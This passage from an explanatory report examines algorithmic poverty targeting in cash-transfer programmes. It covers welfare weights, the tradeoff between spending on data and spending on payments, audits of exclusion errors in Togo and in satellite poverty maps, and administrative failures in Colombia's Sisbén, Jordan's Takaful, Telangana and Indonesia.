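| 1,000 | $0.15 | 62.7 | 15.2 | 28.6 | 11.6 |

The best of the four sizes is 300 places when ρ is 1 and 450 when ρ is 3. The model, budget and households are the same in both cases, so the change in the value parameter ρ alone raises the best coverage from 30% to 45%. The switch happens when ρ is a little above 2.

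Raising ρ from 1 to 3 has two opposite effects. The value of the first cent paid to a non-poor household falls from a half to an eighth of the value of the first cent paid to a poor one, which favours a stricter programme. Each additional cent also loses value faster as the payment grows, which favours smaller payments to more people. When the payment falls from 50 to 33 cents, a poor recipient keeps 70% of its welfare gain with a ρ of 1 and 76% with a ρ of 3. In this district the second effect is slightly stronger.

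Having 450 places is only 1.4% better than having 300. If delivering each payment cost two cents a day, 300 places would be better even with a ρ of 3. The result also depends on counting what non-poor recipients gain. If only poor households' gains count, the best number of places is 150 with a ρ of 1 and 300 with a ρ of 3. So an official has to decide both how much extra weight the poorest deserve and whether money that reaches non-poor people has any value.

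The larger losses come from extreme program sizes. With a ρ of 3, offering only 150 places gives up 15% of the best available gain, and paying everyone gives up 22%. With a ρ of 1, the losses are 4% and 11%.

*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* notes that most welfare functions tolerate some exclusion errors, because extra money for the poor people who are included can outweigh the loss to those left out. For example, 150 places comes out best in the column for poor households with a ρ of 1, although a programme of that size misses 190 of the 300 poor households. People who believe that every poor household has a right to support would reject that conclusion. According to the book, the growing use of human rights arguments is building a consensus for giving exclusion errors more weight.

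### Paying for places or paying for data

The district example assumes a fixed model, but a government can also spend part of its budget on collecting more data, which leaves less for payments. A proxy means test cannot rank households that nobody has interviewed, and the median registry in low- and middle-income countries covers only 21% of households.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) examined this choice with Ethiopia's 2015 living standards survey. The researchers trained a regression to predict the consumption of 4,694 households from 54 traits, such as assets, housing and family size, and tested it on households left out of training. They then varied the share of households with interview data and the share receiving a payment. An interview cost $13 and a payment was $100 a year, or about 8% of an average household's annual consumption.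 Both amounts were adjusted for price differences between countries. Households without interview data got the average prediction, so the programme could choose among them only at random.

The researchers started from a programme they considered typical, which had data on 20% of households and paid 5%. They first judged it by how many households it reached below the $3.00 poverty line, a group that made up about a third of the population. Adding a percentage point of places helped much more than adding a percentage point of data, but it also cost about eight times as much. Both therefore gave about the same gain for the money, so the typical programme was already dividing its budget efficiently. As the budget grew, the best plan was to expand places and data together.

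They then replaced the count with a welfare function, using a ρ of 3 as Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken had done in comparing targeted and universal programmes. By this measure, the typical programme was no longer efficient, because it could have increased welfare at the same total cost by interviewing more households and paying fewer. A government building a programme from nothing should, by the same measure, spend much of its initial budget on data.

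The two objectives differ because, in a count, reaching a household just below the line adds as much as reaching one in extreme poverty. A third of Ethiopian households were below the line, so even an inaccurate ranking would often find a household that counts. Under the welfare function, $100 is worth several times more to the poorest than to those near the line, and finding the poorest requires interviews. Both objectives are common in this field, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues observe that people often choose between them somewhat arbitrarily.

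In the invented district, a ρ of 3 favoured paying more households, whereas in Ethiopia it favoured paying fewer and interviewing more. The results are compatible because the district had a fixed model and could shrink its payments, while the government in the Ethiopian simulation could buy better information but had to keep each payment at $100. In a further simulation, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues kept data coverage at 20% and varied the payment size. For small budgets, the best plan was to make large payments to few households. Above a certain budget, it switched abruptly to smaller payments to many. The abrupt switch disappeared when they let data coverage, the number of places and payment size all vary.

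The practical advice therefore depends on which things a government can change and how long the data last. At the study's prices, interviews would take about a third of the typical programme's spending if they were used for one year of payments, but about 9% if they were used for five. This strengthens the case for collecting data, although part of the advantage would disappear as the registry aged. Collecting data first also delays payments. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a planner who can wait for more observations before choosing recipients, and shows that waiting can reduce welfare when inequality is high.

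Earlier theory mostly favoured adding places over improving predictions. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2023) compared the benefit of a small increase in places with that of a small improvement in prediction, before costs. In a simple model with normally distributed benefits, the ratio of the first to the second is roughly γ ÷ α, where γ² is the share of variation that the model explains and α is the share of people the programme can help. If a model explains 25% of the variation and there are places for 5% of people, the ratio is about 10. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, reached a similar conclusion about finding the neediest people and also tested it on records of German jobseekers. Better prediction helped most when a model explained almost none or almost all of the variation.

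The hypothetical country with 300 poor households in every 1,000 shows the same pattern. With places for 30% of households, the exclusion error is 36%. Raising coverage to 40% cuts it to 24%, while a model that explains 60% of the variation instead of 50% cuts it only to 31%. But the extra places cost a third more in payments and raise the inclusion error from 36% to 43%, while the better model lowers both errors. The 2025 paper ignores this difference because it assumes that selecting someone who is not in need does no harm. That may suit a programme that only screens people for further help, but a cash programme with a fixed budget pays for every inclusion error.

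*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares predicting individual need with sending resources to the worst-off units, such as neighbourhoods or schools. Individual prediction was better only when the units were similar to one another and the budget was high. When units differ greatly, paying the poorest ones reaches mostly needy people without the cost of prediction. This result depends on local staff being able to avoid most of the best-off people within a unit. The model also gives every recipient the same gain, up to a ceiling, so its simplest version gives no extra credit for reaching the poorest. A welfare function with a ρ of 3 would give that credit and make individual prediction more valuable.

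### Recovering the values behind an existing programme

A cutoff shows only how a programme weighs inclusion errors against exclusion errors. The full ranking is more informative because it shows which kinds of households the programme puts first. But the ranking is hard to interpret, since a group may rank high either because officials value its welfare more or because the payment helps it more.

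Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for separating the two explanations. They first estimate how much the programme changes each household's outcomes, ideally from a randomised trial. They then search for the values that would make the observed ranking most likely. In the Mexican case they studied, the value of paying a household has this form:

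value = w × (β₁ × rise in log consumption + β₂ × change in sick days + β₃ × change in missed school days + 1)

Here w is the household's weight, which can depend on its income, size and other traits. The β terms are the weights on outcomes, and the 1 is the value of making the payment regardless of its measured effects. Suppose two households have the same rank, but the payment raises log consumption by 0.20 for the first and 0.10 for the second. If β₁ is 6 and there are no other effects, the payment is worth 2.2 for the first household and 1.6 for the second, before applying w. Ranking them equally makes sense only if the programme gives the first household a weight about 27% lower than the second's.

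The method requires some traits that affect how much households gain but not how much the programme values those households, because otherwise the household weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that detailed family composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, met this condition.

They applied the method to Progresa, which began paying poor Mexican families in 1997 on condition that they visited doctors and sent their children to school. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, and the rest joined in 2000. The main analysis covered 7,767 households with at least one child aged five or under and one aged 6 to 16. On average, the programme raised log consumption by 0.149 and reduced sick days by 0.165 per young child, with little effect on school attendance.

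The next table shows the programme's priorities and the values consistent with them. Positive numbers mean a higher rank or weight. The last column comes from a 2023 survey in which 429 Mexican residents made hypothetical choices between households.

| Trait | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
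| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each extra member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head completed middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

Progresa ranked indigenous households much higher than others with similar traits, but the payments also raised their consumption more. After accounting for this, the implied weight on indigenous households was about 17% lower than on others. The programme favoured poorer and larger households, and those whose heads had less education, more than their gains from the payments could explain. In 2003 the government changed the score to raise the priority of older and smaller households. The new score implied a small positive weight on indigenous households, close to what residents favoured, and a smaller preference for low-income households.

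The estimates also suggest that the programme put more weight on consumption than the families did. Families choose how to spend the money, so a nonzero β means that the programme values an outcome differently from them. The estimated weight on consumption, β₁, was 6.07, whereas the weights on sickness and schooling were small and imprecisely estimated. Residents put more weight on children's health than the programme did.

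Officials can also use the method to turn a chosen set of values into a ranking of households. A programme that valued only schooling would have put smaller and richer households first. One that followed the residents' values would have given indigenous households a priority of 2.29 instead of 0.61. Even a large change in who gets paid can have little effect on average outcomes. Here, missed school days would have fallen only from 0.169 to 0.162 a month per child, and sick days from 0.645 to 0.634.

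Such an audit could mislead readers if its assumptions are wrong. If officials did care about family composition, some of that concern would appear in the results as concern for outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who values needy households and uses low food spending as a sign of need. If the payment raises food spending most in those households, and the analyst leaves out the traits that signal need, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the policymaker values everyone equally and cares about food. Similarly, if the analyst leaves out race, a programme biased by race may appear to favour an income level that is correlated with race.

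The choice of outcomes matters too, because the method treats any unmeasured effect as zero or worthless. For Progresa, the unmeasured effects include families' long-term investments, which earlier research found to be important. The analysis also ignores differences in how much recipients share with their neighbours, because the trial could measure only the average effect on other households.

The result for indigenous households is sensitive to such choices. The implied weight became positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logs, or when they used only the division into eligible and ineligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases it was still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households, but not that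 Progresa undervalued them. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), the researchers' plain-language summary, describes the evidence for a lower weight only as "some evidence".

The estimated weights are the values that would justify the ranking, but even a sound estimate does not show what officials intended. Progresa's designers classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then built a score to predict that classification from other traits. They were not ranking households by expected gains, and they could not have known the trial's results when they designed the score. Officials who saw the estimated weights might well have changed the ranking.

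The team suggests that governments could audit a proposed formula before adopting it, and that civil society groups could do so without official permission. Both would need good estimates of who gains how much, which usually means a randomised pilot. Calculating the simpler ratio behind a cutoff requires only the survey used to build the formula.

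## Checking who is wrongly excluded

An exclusion error rate is an average over the households in a test sample. One programme with a 30% rate may miss poor families fairly evenly, while another with the same rate misses most of the poor in one region or ethnic group. The rate also leaves out anyone the sample did not cover. An audit therefore has to look for people missing from the data as well as for uneven errors among those the model scored.

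### People the model never scores

Suppose a model has an exclusion error of 30% on paper, so it selects 70 of every 100 poor households that it scores. In a region with 1,000 poor households, it would reach 700 if all of them were on the social registry. If half are missing from the registry, the model scores 500 and reaches 350, and the real exclusion error is 65%. In general:

overall exclusion error = 1 − (share of poor households with a score × share of those that the programme selects)

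| Poor households with a score | Poor households reached | Overall exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 | 30% |
| 80% | 560 | 44% |
| 50% | 350 | 65% |
| 21% | 147 | 85% |

The last row uses the median registry coverage in low- and middle-income countries. Coverage ranges from less than 1% of households in Belize to over 99% in Argentina, according to a review that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite. The 85% is a rough guide, because a registry that starts with the poorest districts will contain more than 21% of the poor.

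A better model cannot correct the exclusion errors caused by an incomplete registry. If half of the poor are unregistered, even a perfect ranking would have an exclusion error of 50%.

When the number of places is fixed, an incomplete registry can make the model look more accurate. In the hypothetical country whose proxies explain half the variation in consumption, 300 of every 1,000 households are poor and the programme has 300 places. If all 1,000 households are on the registry, the inclusion and exclusion errors are both 36%. If only a random half are registered, the model chooses 300 of 500 households, and 137 of the 150 poor households on the registry get a place. An auditor who checks only the registry finds an exclusion error of 9%, but when all 300 poor households are counted, both errors are 54%.

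Phone-based targeting leaves out different people because phone ownership is uneven. In Togo's 2018–19 national survey, 65% of individuals owned a phone and about 15% lived in a household without one, Aiken and colleagues report. Ownership was 79% among men and 53% among women overall, and 71% and 33% in rural areas. If poor rural people owned phones at those rates and a model selected half of the poor phone owners of each sex, the programme would reach about 36% of poor rural men and 17% of poor rural women. A comparison of phone owners alone would show no difference between the sexes. The real gap in Novissi was probably smaller because phone ownership had grown since the survey, and several people could register on one shared phone if each had a SIM card and a voter number.

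Households that gave interviewers no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 per person per day, compared with $2.59 for those whose number matched an operator's records. Some households that gave no number may have had a phone but not wanted further calls. The model also could not score 27% of the SIM cards that people used to register for the rural phase, because those cards had no outgoing calls or texts in the previous months. Many were probably new or spare cards.

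Multiplying the losses at each step can mislead, because the same people can be excluded at more than one step. Novissi reached 29% of the poorest phone users. Multiplying the 47% who managed to register by the 47% of the poor that the phone model found in the full sample would give only 22%, but the model found 61% of the poor people who registered. Perhaps poor people who registered also tended to have low phone scores, or perhaps the model works best on people who hear about programmes and sign up.

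All these people at least appear in a survey, but displaced people may not. Togo's national survey drew 540 of the country's roughly 6,000 census areas, and an area's chance of selection depended on its population in 2011. A settlement that displaced families built after that year would have had little chance of being included. The calculated exclusion error leaves out people who are missing from both the registry and the survey. If the region with 1,000 poor households also had 200 poor displaced households that no survey listed, the true exclusion error would be 71%, but the calculation would still give 65%. To find such people, someone has to go and count them, as interviewers did in the settlement in Kismayo.

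### Group tests and why they conflict

For the people who do have scores, auditors commonly compare groups on three measures:

- selection relative to need, which is the share of a group that the programme selects minus the share that is poor;
- the exclusion error within each group;
- the ranking error, which is a household's rank by predicted consumption minus its rank by measured consumption, divided by the number of households and averaged over the group. With the poorest household ranked first, a positive average means that the model makes the group look richer than it is.

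A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a district has 1,000 village households and 1,000 city households, and a model sorts them into "likely" and "unlikely" bands. In both places, 70% of households in the likely band are poor, as are 10% of those in the unlikely band. The likely band contains 400 village households but only 100 city households. The villages therefore have 340 poor households and the city has 160, and the programme has 500 places.

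| How officials divide the 500 places | Village places | City places | Village exclusion error | City exclusion error | Poor households reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff for everyone | 400 | 100 | 18% | 56% | 350 |
| In proportion to each group's poor | 340 | 160 | 30% | 53% | 314 |
| To equalise exclusion errors | 256 | 244 | 47% | 47% | 264 |

With the same cutoff, a poor city household is much more likely to be excluded than a poor village household, although the model treats any two households with the same score alike. Dividing the places by need corrects the number of recipients in each group, but their exclusion errors still differ widely. Equalising the errors means taking places from village households that are probably poor and giving them to city households that are probably not poor. This change reaches 14 more poor households in the city and 101 fewer in the villages.

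The loss of accuracy is large because the model has so little information about city households. With a proxy that separated poor city households from other city households, officials could narrow the gap without taking much from the villages. Until they have one, they must choose between reaching as many poor households as possible and giving every poor household a similar chance of being reached. Someone who thinks poor families have an equal claim wherever they live could reasonably accept some drop in the total number reached, though probably not one this large.

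The ranking error can miss problems that the other measures detect. Because predictions are pulled toward the average, a model tends to rank a group's poorest members too high and its richest too low. These errors can cancel out, so a group's average ranking error can be zero even when the model ranks many of its poor members above the cutoff.

Programmes in Latin America have faced these conflicts in practice. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that targeting systems there and in other regions have exclusion and inclusion errors both above 25%. Noriega-Campero, who works on newer targeting algorithms at the company Prosperia, reports helping to implement them in Colombia, Costa Rica, Panama and Honduras. The team's 2020 paper, *Algorithmic Targeting of Social Policies*, covers both the accuracy and the fairness of such systems. According to Aiken and colleagues'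 summary, tensions over which fairness test to apply, which groups to put first and whether to deliberately favour some groups lead administrators to make complicated compromises.

### The audit in Togo

Aiken and colleagues checked the phone model and its alternatives for differences by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They also grouped everyone with at least one sign of vulnerability, such as being over 60 or having more than five children. They used the national simulation and classified each household by the traits of its head.

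The phone model did not wrongly exclude women systematically more often than men. It also did not produce significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or types of household, though its accuracy varied slightly between groups. No method selected every group exactly in proportion to its poverty, although none used ethnicity or religion as a criterion. Geographic targeting deviated most from this, probably because ethnic and religious groups are concentrated in particular regions.

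These results are reassuring about the phone model compared with the maps the government might have used instead, but they don't cover everyone. The sample left out the third of surveyed households without matching phone records. The results also compare households headed by women with those headed by men, whereas Novissi paid individuals, so they don't show how wives in households headed by their husbands fared. In the rural phone survey, which the researchers weighted to represent subscribers in the area, only 23% were women, so much of the exclusion of women had probably happened before the model scored anyone.

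Exclusion rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. An ethnic group that makes up 5% of the 4,171 households in the sample has about 209, of which about 60 would be among the poorest 29%. If the programme missed half of those 60, the margin of error on the group's estimated exclusion rate would be about 13 percentage points either way. Finding no significant difference for such a group is therefore weak evidence that there is none. An auditor who cares about a small group needs to interview extra households from it.

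### Cities and villages on satellite maps

Poverty maps made from satellite images have guided aid in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) tested such maps with survey data from ten countries in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*. In each country, they trained a model on three quarters of the surveyed areas and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. They then simulated a programme for the poorest fifth of the test areas.

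| Where the programme operates | Exclusion error across the ten countries |
|---|---|
| Whole country | 29–46% |
| Urban areas only | 35–54% |
| Rural areas only | 27–62% |

Much of the maps' national accuracy comes from distinguishing cities from countryside. They are less accurate at distinguishing a poor neighbourhood from a slightly better-off one, so a government that runs a programme only in its cities should not rely on the national error rate.

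The national programmes also divided aid unevenly. In eight countries, rural areas' share of aid was 1 to 5 percentage points lower than it would have been with the survey data. In the other two, the Philippines and the United States, it was 2 to 3 points higher, at the expense of poor urban areas.

The rural shortfall comes mostly from predictions being pulled toward the average. Villages are poorer, so an imprecise model overestimates their wealth and underestimates that of cities. To see whether satellite images were to blame, the researchers added random noise to the surveyed wealth until it was as inaccurate as the predictions. In most countries the noisy figures overestimated rural wealth even more than the predictions did, so any equally imprecise method might have put villages at a disadvantage. In the Philippines and the United States, by contrast, noise alone would have favoured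 the cities. Wealth there is less closely linked to urbanisation, and the model probably treated built-up land as a sign of wealth.

The researchers tried two corrections. The first shifted all urban and all rural predictions so that each group's average matched the survey. This often helped, but it always moved aid toward rural areas, so it could worsen exclusion in the two countries where the urban poor were already losing out, and it created a new bias in Mexico. The second set separate cutoffs so that urban and rural areas each received their share of places in the program. This brought the division of aid close to what the survey data would have produced, though partly because the training and test areas came from the same survey. Separate cutoffs also don't improve the choice of areas within cities. Both corrections require reliable urban and rural labels for every area on the map,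 and neither helped much when the researchers used labels predicted from the same images.

Errors can also vary at a smaller scale. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found that prediction error was 10.8% higher in divisions that differed economically from their neighbours, such as a poor community surrounded by prosperous ones. They suspect that satellite data blur neighbouring places together, but have not confirmed this.

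### When the label is wrong for some groups

All these audits compare predictions with a survey measure of living standards, which can itself be biased. Dietrich and colleagues trained separate models on recall and diary data in Tanzania, and on harvest-season and lean-season interviews in Malawi. They judged the Tanzanian models against the diary data and the Malawian models against the harvest-season interviews.

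| Training data | Households classified as poor | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, diary | 117 of 300 | 36% | 36% |
| Tanzania, recall | 159 of 300 | 21% | 42% |
| Malawi, harvest season | 719 of 1,125 | 13% | 18% |
| Malawi, lean season | 855 of 1,125 | 6% | 26% |

For its main models, the paper reports exclusion errors of 7% in Malawi and 11% in Tanzania, as shares of all households. As shares of the poor, the errors are 11% and 25%, based on the paper's counts.

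The recall and lean-season models have lower exclusion error, but they spread the fixed budget over more households, and the welfare loss fell mainly on small households. In Tanzania, small households lost about 8 percentage points more welfare with the recall model than with the diary model, while large households lost less than 3 points more.

The likely reason is that the person answering for a large household does not know everything the others eat and buy. Recall therefore understates consumption most in large households, and the model overstates how strongly household size predicts poverty. A small household with the same true consumption then ranks behind a large one. The definition of consumption also matters. Recall bias accounted for about 40% of small households' welfare loss when the researchers divided household consumption by the number of members, and 80% when they divided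 it by the square root of household size.

In Malawi, the problem was seasonal changes in poverty. Between the harvest and the lean months, the poverty rate rose from 46% to 57% among small households and from 77% to 84% among larger ones. The two models disagreed about 16% of small households and 5% of large ones. Household size also changes as people leave for seasonal work and return. When the researchers simulated these changes month by month, the classification of small households was twice as sensitive to them as that of large ones.

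An ordinary audit would have missed the Tanzanian bias. Suppose a couple lives on $2.00 per person per day and a family of seven on $2.20, but the person answering for the family forgets a fifth of its consumption, so the survey records $1.76. A programme that can pay only one of the two households would choose the family. An auditor using the same survey would call that decision correct, even though the couple is poorer and was wrongly excluded. Dietrich and colleagues could detect the bias only because the original survey had given diaries to a random group of households.

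The audit in Togo has the same weakness. It used household consumption as the truth, so if the survey understated or overstated consumption for some ethnic group or type of family, the comparison between groups would carry that error. In Sri Lanka, the choice of label changed which places counted as poorest. An index of household assets identified only 17 of the 25 larger administrative divisions that were poorest by consumption, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss almost a third of them.

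Auditors can look for label bias by measuring a random subsample again with another method, such as diaries or questions about skipped meals, and checking whether the two measures disagree more for some groups. Better measurement can settle some disagreements, as when a diary records food that a respondent forgot. Other disagreements depend on what people mean by poverty. A family that spends heavily on medicine for a disabled child may have higher consumption than its neighbours and still eat less. If a programme turns that family away, whether it has made an exclusion error depends on whether its designers meant to relieve low consumption or lack of food.

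## Running the system: secrecy, outdated data and appeals in Colombia, Jordan, India and Indonesia

A test on survey data shows how many poor households a model would miss if officials applied it once, to accurate answers. In a running programme, interviewers make mistakes, families' circumstances change, agencies remove recipients they suspect, and some excluded people try to get back in. These events can raise or lower inclusion and exclusion errors even when the formula and cutoff stay the same. Colombia has one of the longest records of these effects.

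### Colombia's Sisbén

Colombia's government has used Sisbén since 1995 to decide who can receive social programmes and subsidised health care, according to Amnesty International's *Colombia* (2026). Municipalities interview households, the National Planning Department turns the answers into a score, and each programme sets its own cutoff. In *Experimenting with Poverty*, a study for the digital rights group Karisma, Lopez (2020) counted 18 national programmes that used the score. Scores then ran from 0 (poorest) to 100. The planning department counted households scoring below 50 as poor, but Familias en Acción, the main cash transfer for poor families with children, had a cutoff of about 30. A family scoring 45 therefore counted as poor but did not qualify for the transfer.

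Slides by Pabon date the four versions of the score to 1995, 2005, 2011 and 2020. The department designed the fourth because the share of people with scores below 50 had been rising since 2011 while official poverty was falling. It concluded that the score no longer measured poverty well and that people were manipulating their answers. In a case study of Familias en Acción from the Universidad de los Andes, García, Galeano and León quote an expert who gave an explanation that does not involve manipulation. The expert compared the third version with Colombia's two official poverty measures, one based on income and the other on deprivations such as poor schooling, and said the score matched neither because its designers had a different idea of poverty.

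The fourth version predicts a household's capacity to earn and sorts households into groups from A, the poorest, to D. A former planning official told García and colleagues that housing conditions, once a large part of the score, now count for almost nothing. Schooling and other social and demographic traits matter more. A woman in Soacha, a city next to Bogotá, described moving from A1 to C7 without warning and losing her transfer. She had heard that having a technical qualification was enough to show that a person could earn.

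If she was right about the cause, her data may have been accurate. A model of earning capacity predicts the typical income of people with her qualification and other traits, even if she cannot find a job that pays that much. Officials have little evidence with which to correct the prediction because many Colombians work informally, about 60% by the estimate of one researcher whom García and colleagues interviewed. A former contractor on the fourth version said that the labour survey used to train the model underrepresents some groups.

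### How many poor families the programme missed

García and colleagues estimated exclusion errors from Colombia's 2023 quality of life survey, which asked households whether they had received Familias en Acción in the past year. The programme was ending that year, and some respondents may have known their payment by another name. The second column therefore also counts households that received the programme's successor, Renta Ciudadana, or the pandemic payment Ingreso Solidario.

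| Target group: families with children in | Exclusion error, Familias en Acción only | Exclusion error, any of the three programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme income poverty, national line | 79% | 71% |
| Income poverty, national line | 80% | 71% |
| Income poverty, international line | 88% | 84% |
| Multidimensional poverty | 78% | 69% |

These error rates are much higher than those of the models in the earlier sections, and the score can account for only part of the difference. Families had to enrol as well as qualify. Familias en Acción held a general enrolment in 2012 and the next in 2021, so a family that missed the first could wait nine years. One mother in Bogotá described queuing from three in the morning for most of a day. People also need identity papers and six months at a fixed address to get a Sisbén score, and many Venezuelan migrants have neither. Among families in extreme income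 poverty, 8.4% of those outside the programme had a migrant as head of household, compared with 0.7% of recipients.

The programme reached 10% of households in the poorest tenth of the population, compared with 18% in the second tenth and 10% in the sixth. A formula that pulls predictions toward the average would still favour the poorest tenth over the sixth, so obstacles such as paperwork, distance and queues probably explain much of this pattern.

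García and colleagues could not tell how much of the exclusion came from bad scores and how much from failed enrolment. Separating the two would have required comparing recipients with everyone whose score qualified them, and the researchers had no access to the scores. Keeping scores from researchers therefore prevents both the government's critics and its defenders from showing how much of the exclusion the formula causes.

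Under Renta Ciudadana, families no longer have to enrol. The government checks their scores twice a year and automatically admits or removes them. This should help families who could not queue to enrol, but a family can now lose its payment because of a wrong score, without any further human step.

### A secret formula and one-sided checks

Lopez asked the planning department which variables the fourth version used to predict earnings and how it had chosen them. The department refused to say, arguing that disclosure could lead people to falsify their information and that this could threaten the country's "macroeconomic and financial stability".

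Without the formula, applicants have to guess what determined their score. The woman from Soacha blamed a diploma. Another, placed in C14, blamed the tidiness of her rented flat, and a third had given up applying because she believed officials would refuse anyone with a television and a stove. If housing counts for almost nothing, the second woman would waste an appeal by arguing about the state of her flat. Lopez reports that some people refused the interview altogether because they feared what it would do to their score.

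The department meanwhile planned to check what households had reported for Sisbén against at least 34 databases, including pension, tax, property and credit records. After an early comparison with pension and health records, it marked 653,000 Sisbén records for verification because the people in them seemed to have high incomes or to be dead. A publicity campaign followed, with examples of recipients who had very high salaries.

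Such checks find inclusion errors much more easily than exclusion errors. A payroll record can show that someone has a good salary, but a missing record proves little, because street vendors don't appear in a payroll database whether they earn well or almost nothing. The checks also start with people already on the registry, so they cannot find a family that nobody has interviewed. A match is only a reason to look again, since the record may belong to someone else with the same name or show a salary that has since ended.

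People with a wrongly high score have to make the case themselves, and it is often unclear to whom. Alcaldía de Medellín's *Respuesta a Derecho de Petición con Radicado 202510423353* (2025) quotes a resident who asked how the city would correct high scores for people in extreme poverty who live in a middling neighbourhood. The city's Sisbén office addressed only what was within its powers, which do not include changing the formula. A planning official told García and colleagues that the department classifies people and the programmes do the targeting. Both answers are accurate, but together they leave nobody responsible for the refusal.

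Colombians can challenge their scores in court through a *tutela*, a fast action to protect constitutional rights. In one case from the Rama Judicial, the national judiciary, a claimant in Bucaramanga wanted a score that matched her social and economic condition (*Acción de tutela 680014003024-2022-00678-00*, 2022). In another, a municipality said that it could not certify a household's classification under the third version because the planning department had deactivated that database, and that scores from the two versions were not comparable. If so, a family that lost its place in the changeover could not use its old score to challenge the new one.

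During the pandemic, an organisation of Afro-Colombian domestic and informal workers, with the legal centre Dejusticia, asked for admission to Ingreso Solidario and for disclosure of its selection criteria. In 2023, the court told the government to take account of caregivers, domestic workers, women and other vulnerable groups when it designs programmes. The ruling may help future applicants, but it came about three years after the emergency payments began.

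### The planned replacement

Amnesty International published its investigation of Sisbén on 3 December 2026. The investigation covers Renta Ciudadana and Colombia Mayor, a payment to poor older people (Rodríguez Rincón, *Sisbén*, 2026). Amnesty's press release, reposted by Tolerance.ca as *Colombie. Le ciblage automatisé et les lacunes du système de protection sociale* (2026), attributes the exclusion of millions of poor people to automated systems such as Sisbén combined with other structural problems. This account of several causes fits the survey evidence, which shows a very large exclusion error but not how much of it the algorithm produces.

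The government is moving to a Universal Income Registry (RUI), which it argues will use real incomes and administrative data (García Blandón, 2026, *¿Adiós al Sisbén?*). A planning official told García and colleagues that the new statistical model was a chance to correct some exclusion errors. When rumours spread that Sisbén was about to disappear, the planning department replied that Sisbén would continue as one source of data within the new registry, which would start on 1 July 2026 (El País, 2026, *¿Se acaba el Sisbén?*). Amnesty gives 31 December 2027 as the start of the gradual replacement.

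More than 119,000 households in the department of Antioquia had a new Sisbén classification by September 2026, and a transition period there runs to July 2027 (Yepes Vidal, 2026, *Más de 119.000 hogares de Antioquia tienen nueva clasificación del Sisbén*). That number does not show how many of the changes were corrections.

Continuous data could reduce both inclusion and exclusion errors for people with formal jobs, because a dismissal would appear in the records as quickly as a pay rise. The data on everyone else are uneven. El País' *¿Usa Nequi?* (2026) reports that transactions in digital wallets will affect access to subsidies. A woman who collects her neighbours' contributions to a funeral in her wallet might look richer than she is, while the income of a trader who deals only in cash would not be recorded.

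In *Informe del Relator Especial sobre la extrema pobreza y los derechos humanos*, De Schutter (2025), the UN's expert on extreme poverty, counts the registry among Colombia's efforts against social stratification. According to Privacy International, which had made a submission to him with Karisma, he also urged that classification not lead to automatic or immediate exclusion. The two positions are consistent, since a government can use better data to decide whom to visit without using it to stop payments before a visit.

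### Jordan, Telangana and Indonesia

Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helped finance, first screens out applicants who fail basic criteria and then ranks the rest with 57 social and economic indicators. Human Rights Watch investigated it in *Automated Neglect* (2023). The indicators included water and electricity use, but a poor family in a badly insulated home with an old heater may use more power than a richer one. Some applicants believed that an old car they needed to reach work or fetch water had counted against them. Jordanian women with foreign husbands cannot pass on their citizenship, and the programme counted only citizens as household members, so their families looked smaller and therefore less needy.

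The agency that runs Takaful did not publish the weights. The government and the World Bank defended the ranking as a cost-effective way to direct a limited budget to the poorest. Human Rights Watch's interviews cannot refute this claim about average performance because they do not yield an error rate. They do identify specific faults, including the rule on foreign husbands, which no gain in average accuracy would justify.

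In the Indian state of Telangana, the problem was record matching. The state's Samagra Vedika system links a person's records across some 30 government databases, and officials used it to find holders of subsidised food cards who had a car, a government job or too high an income. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled about 1.86 million cards, according to a 2024 investigation by the Reporters' Collective for Al Jazeera. Families received no notice. One widow in Hyderabad lost her card because the system confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name.

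India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana in 2022 to check the cancellations in the field. About 492,000 people applied for a new check, and officials found 15,471 of the first 205,734 cases eligible, or 7.5%. The rule for setting cutoffs would justify a removal with a 7.5% chance of being wrong unless wrongly removing an eligible family is more than 12 times as bad as giving rations to an ineligible one. But that rule compares removal only with doing nothing, and Telangana could also have visited each family before cancelling its card. That would have kept most of the savings and spared the people who went without rations for years. The 7.5% also leaves out eligible families who never applied.

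In 2025 Indonesia merged its main welfare databases into a single national registry, run by the statistics office, that ranks families in ten groups from poorest to richest. The social affairs ministry soon removed about 1.9 million families, which it classed as inclusion errors, from food and cash aid. In February 2026 it stopped paying the health insurance premiums of about 11 million people, and some kidney patients found out when they arrived for dialysis.

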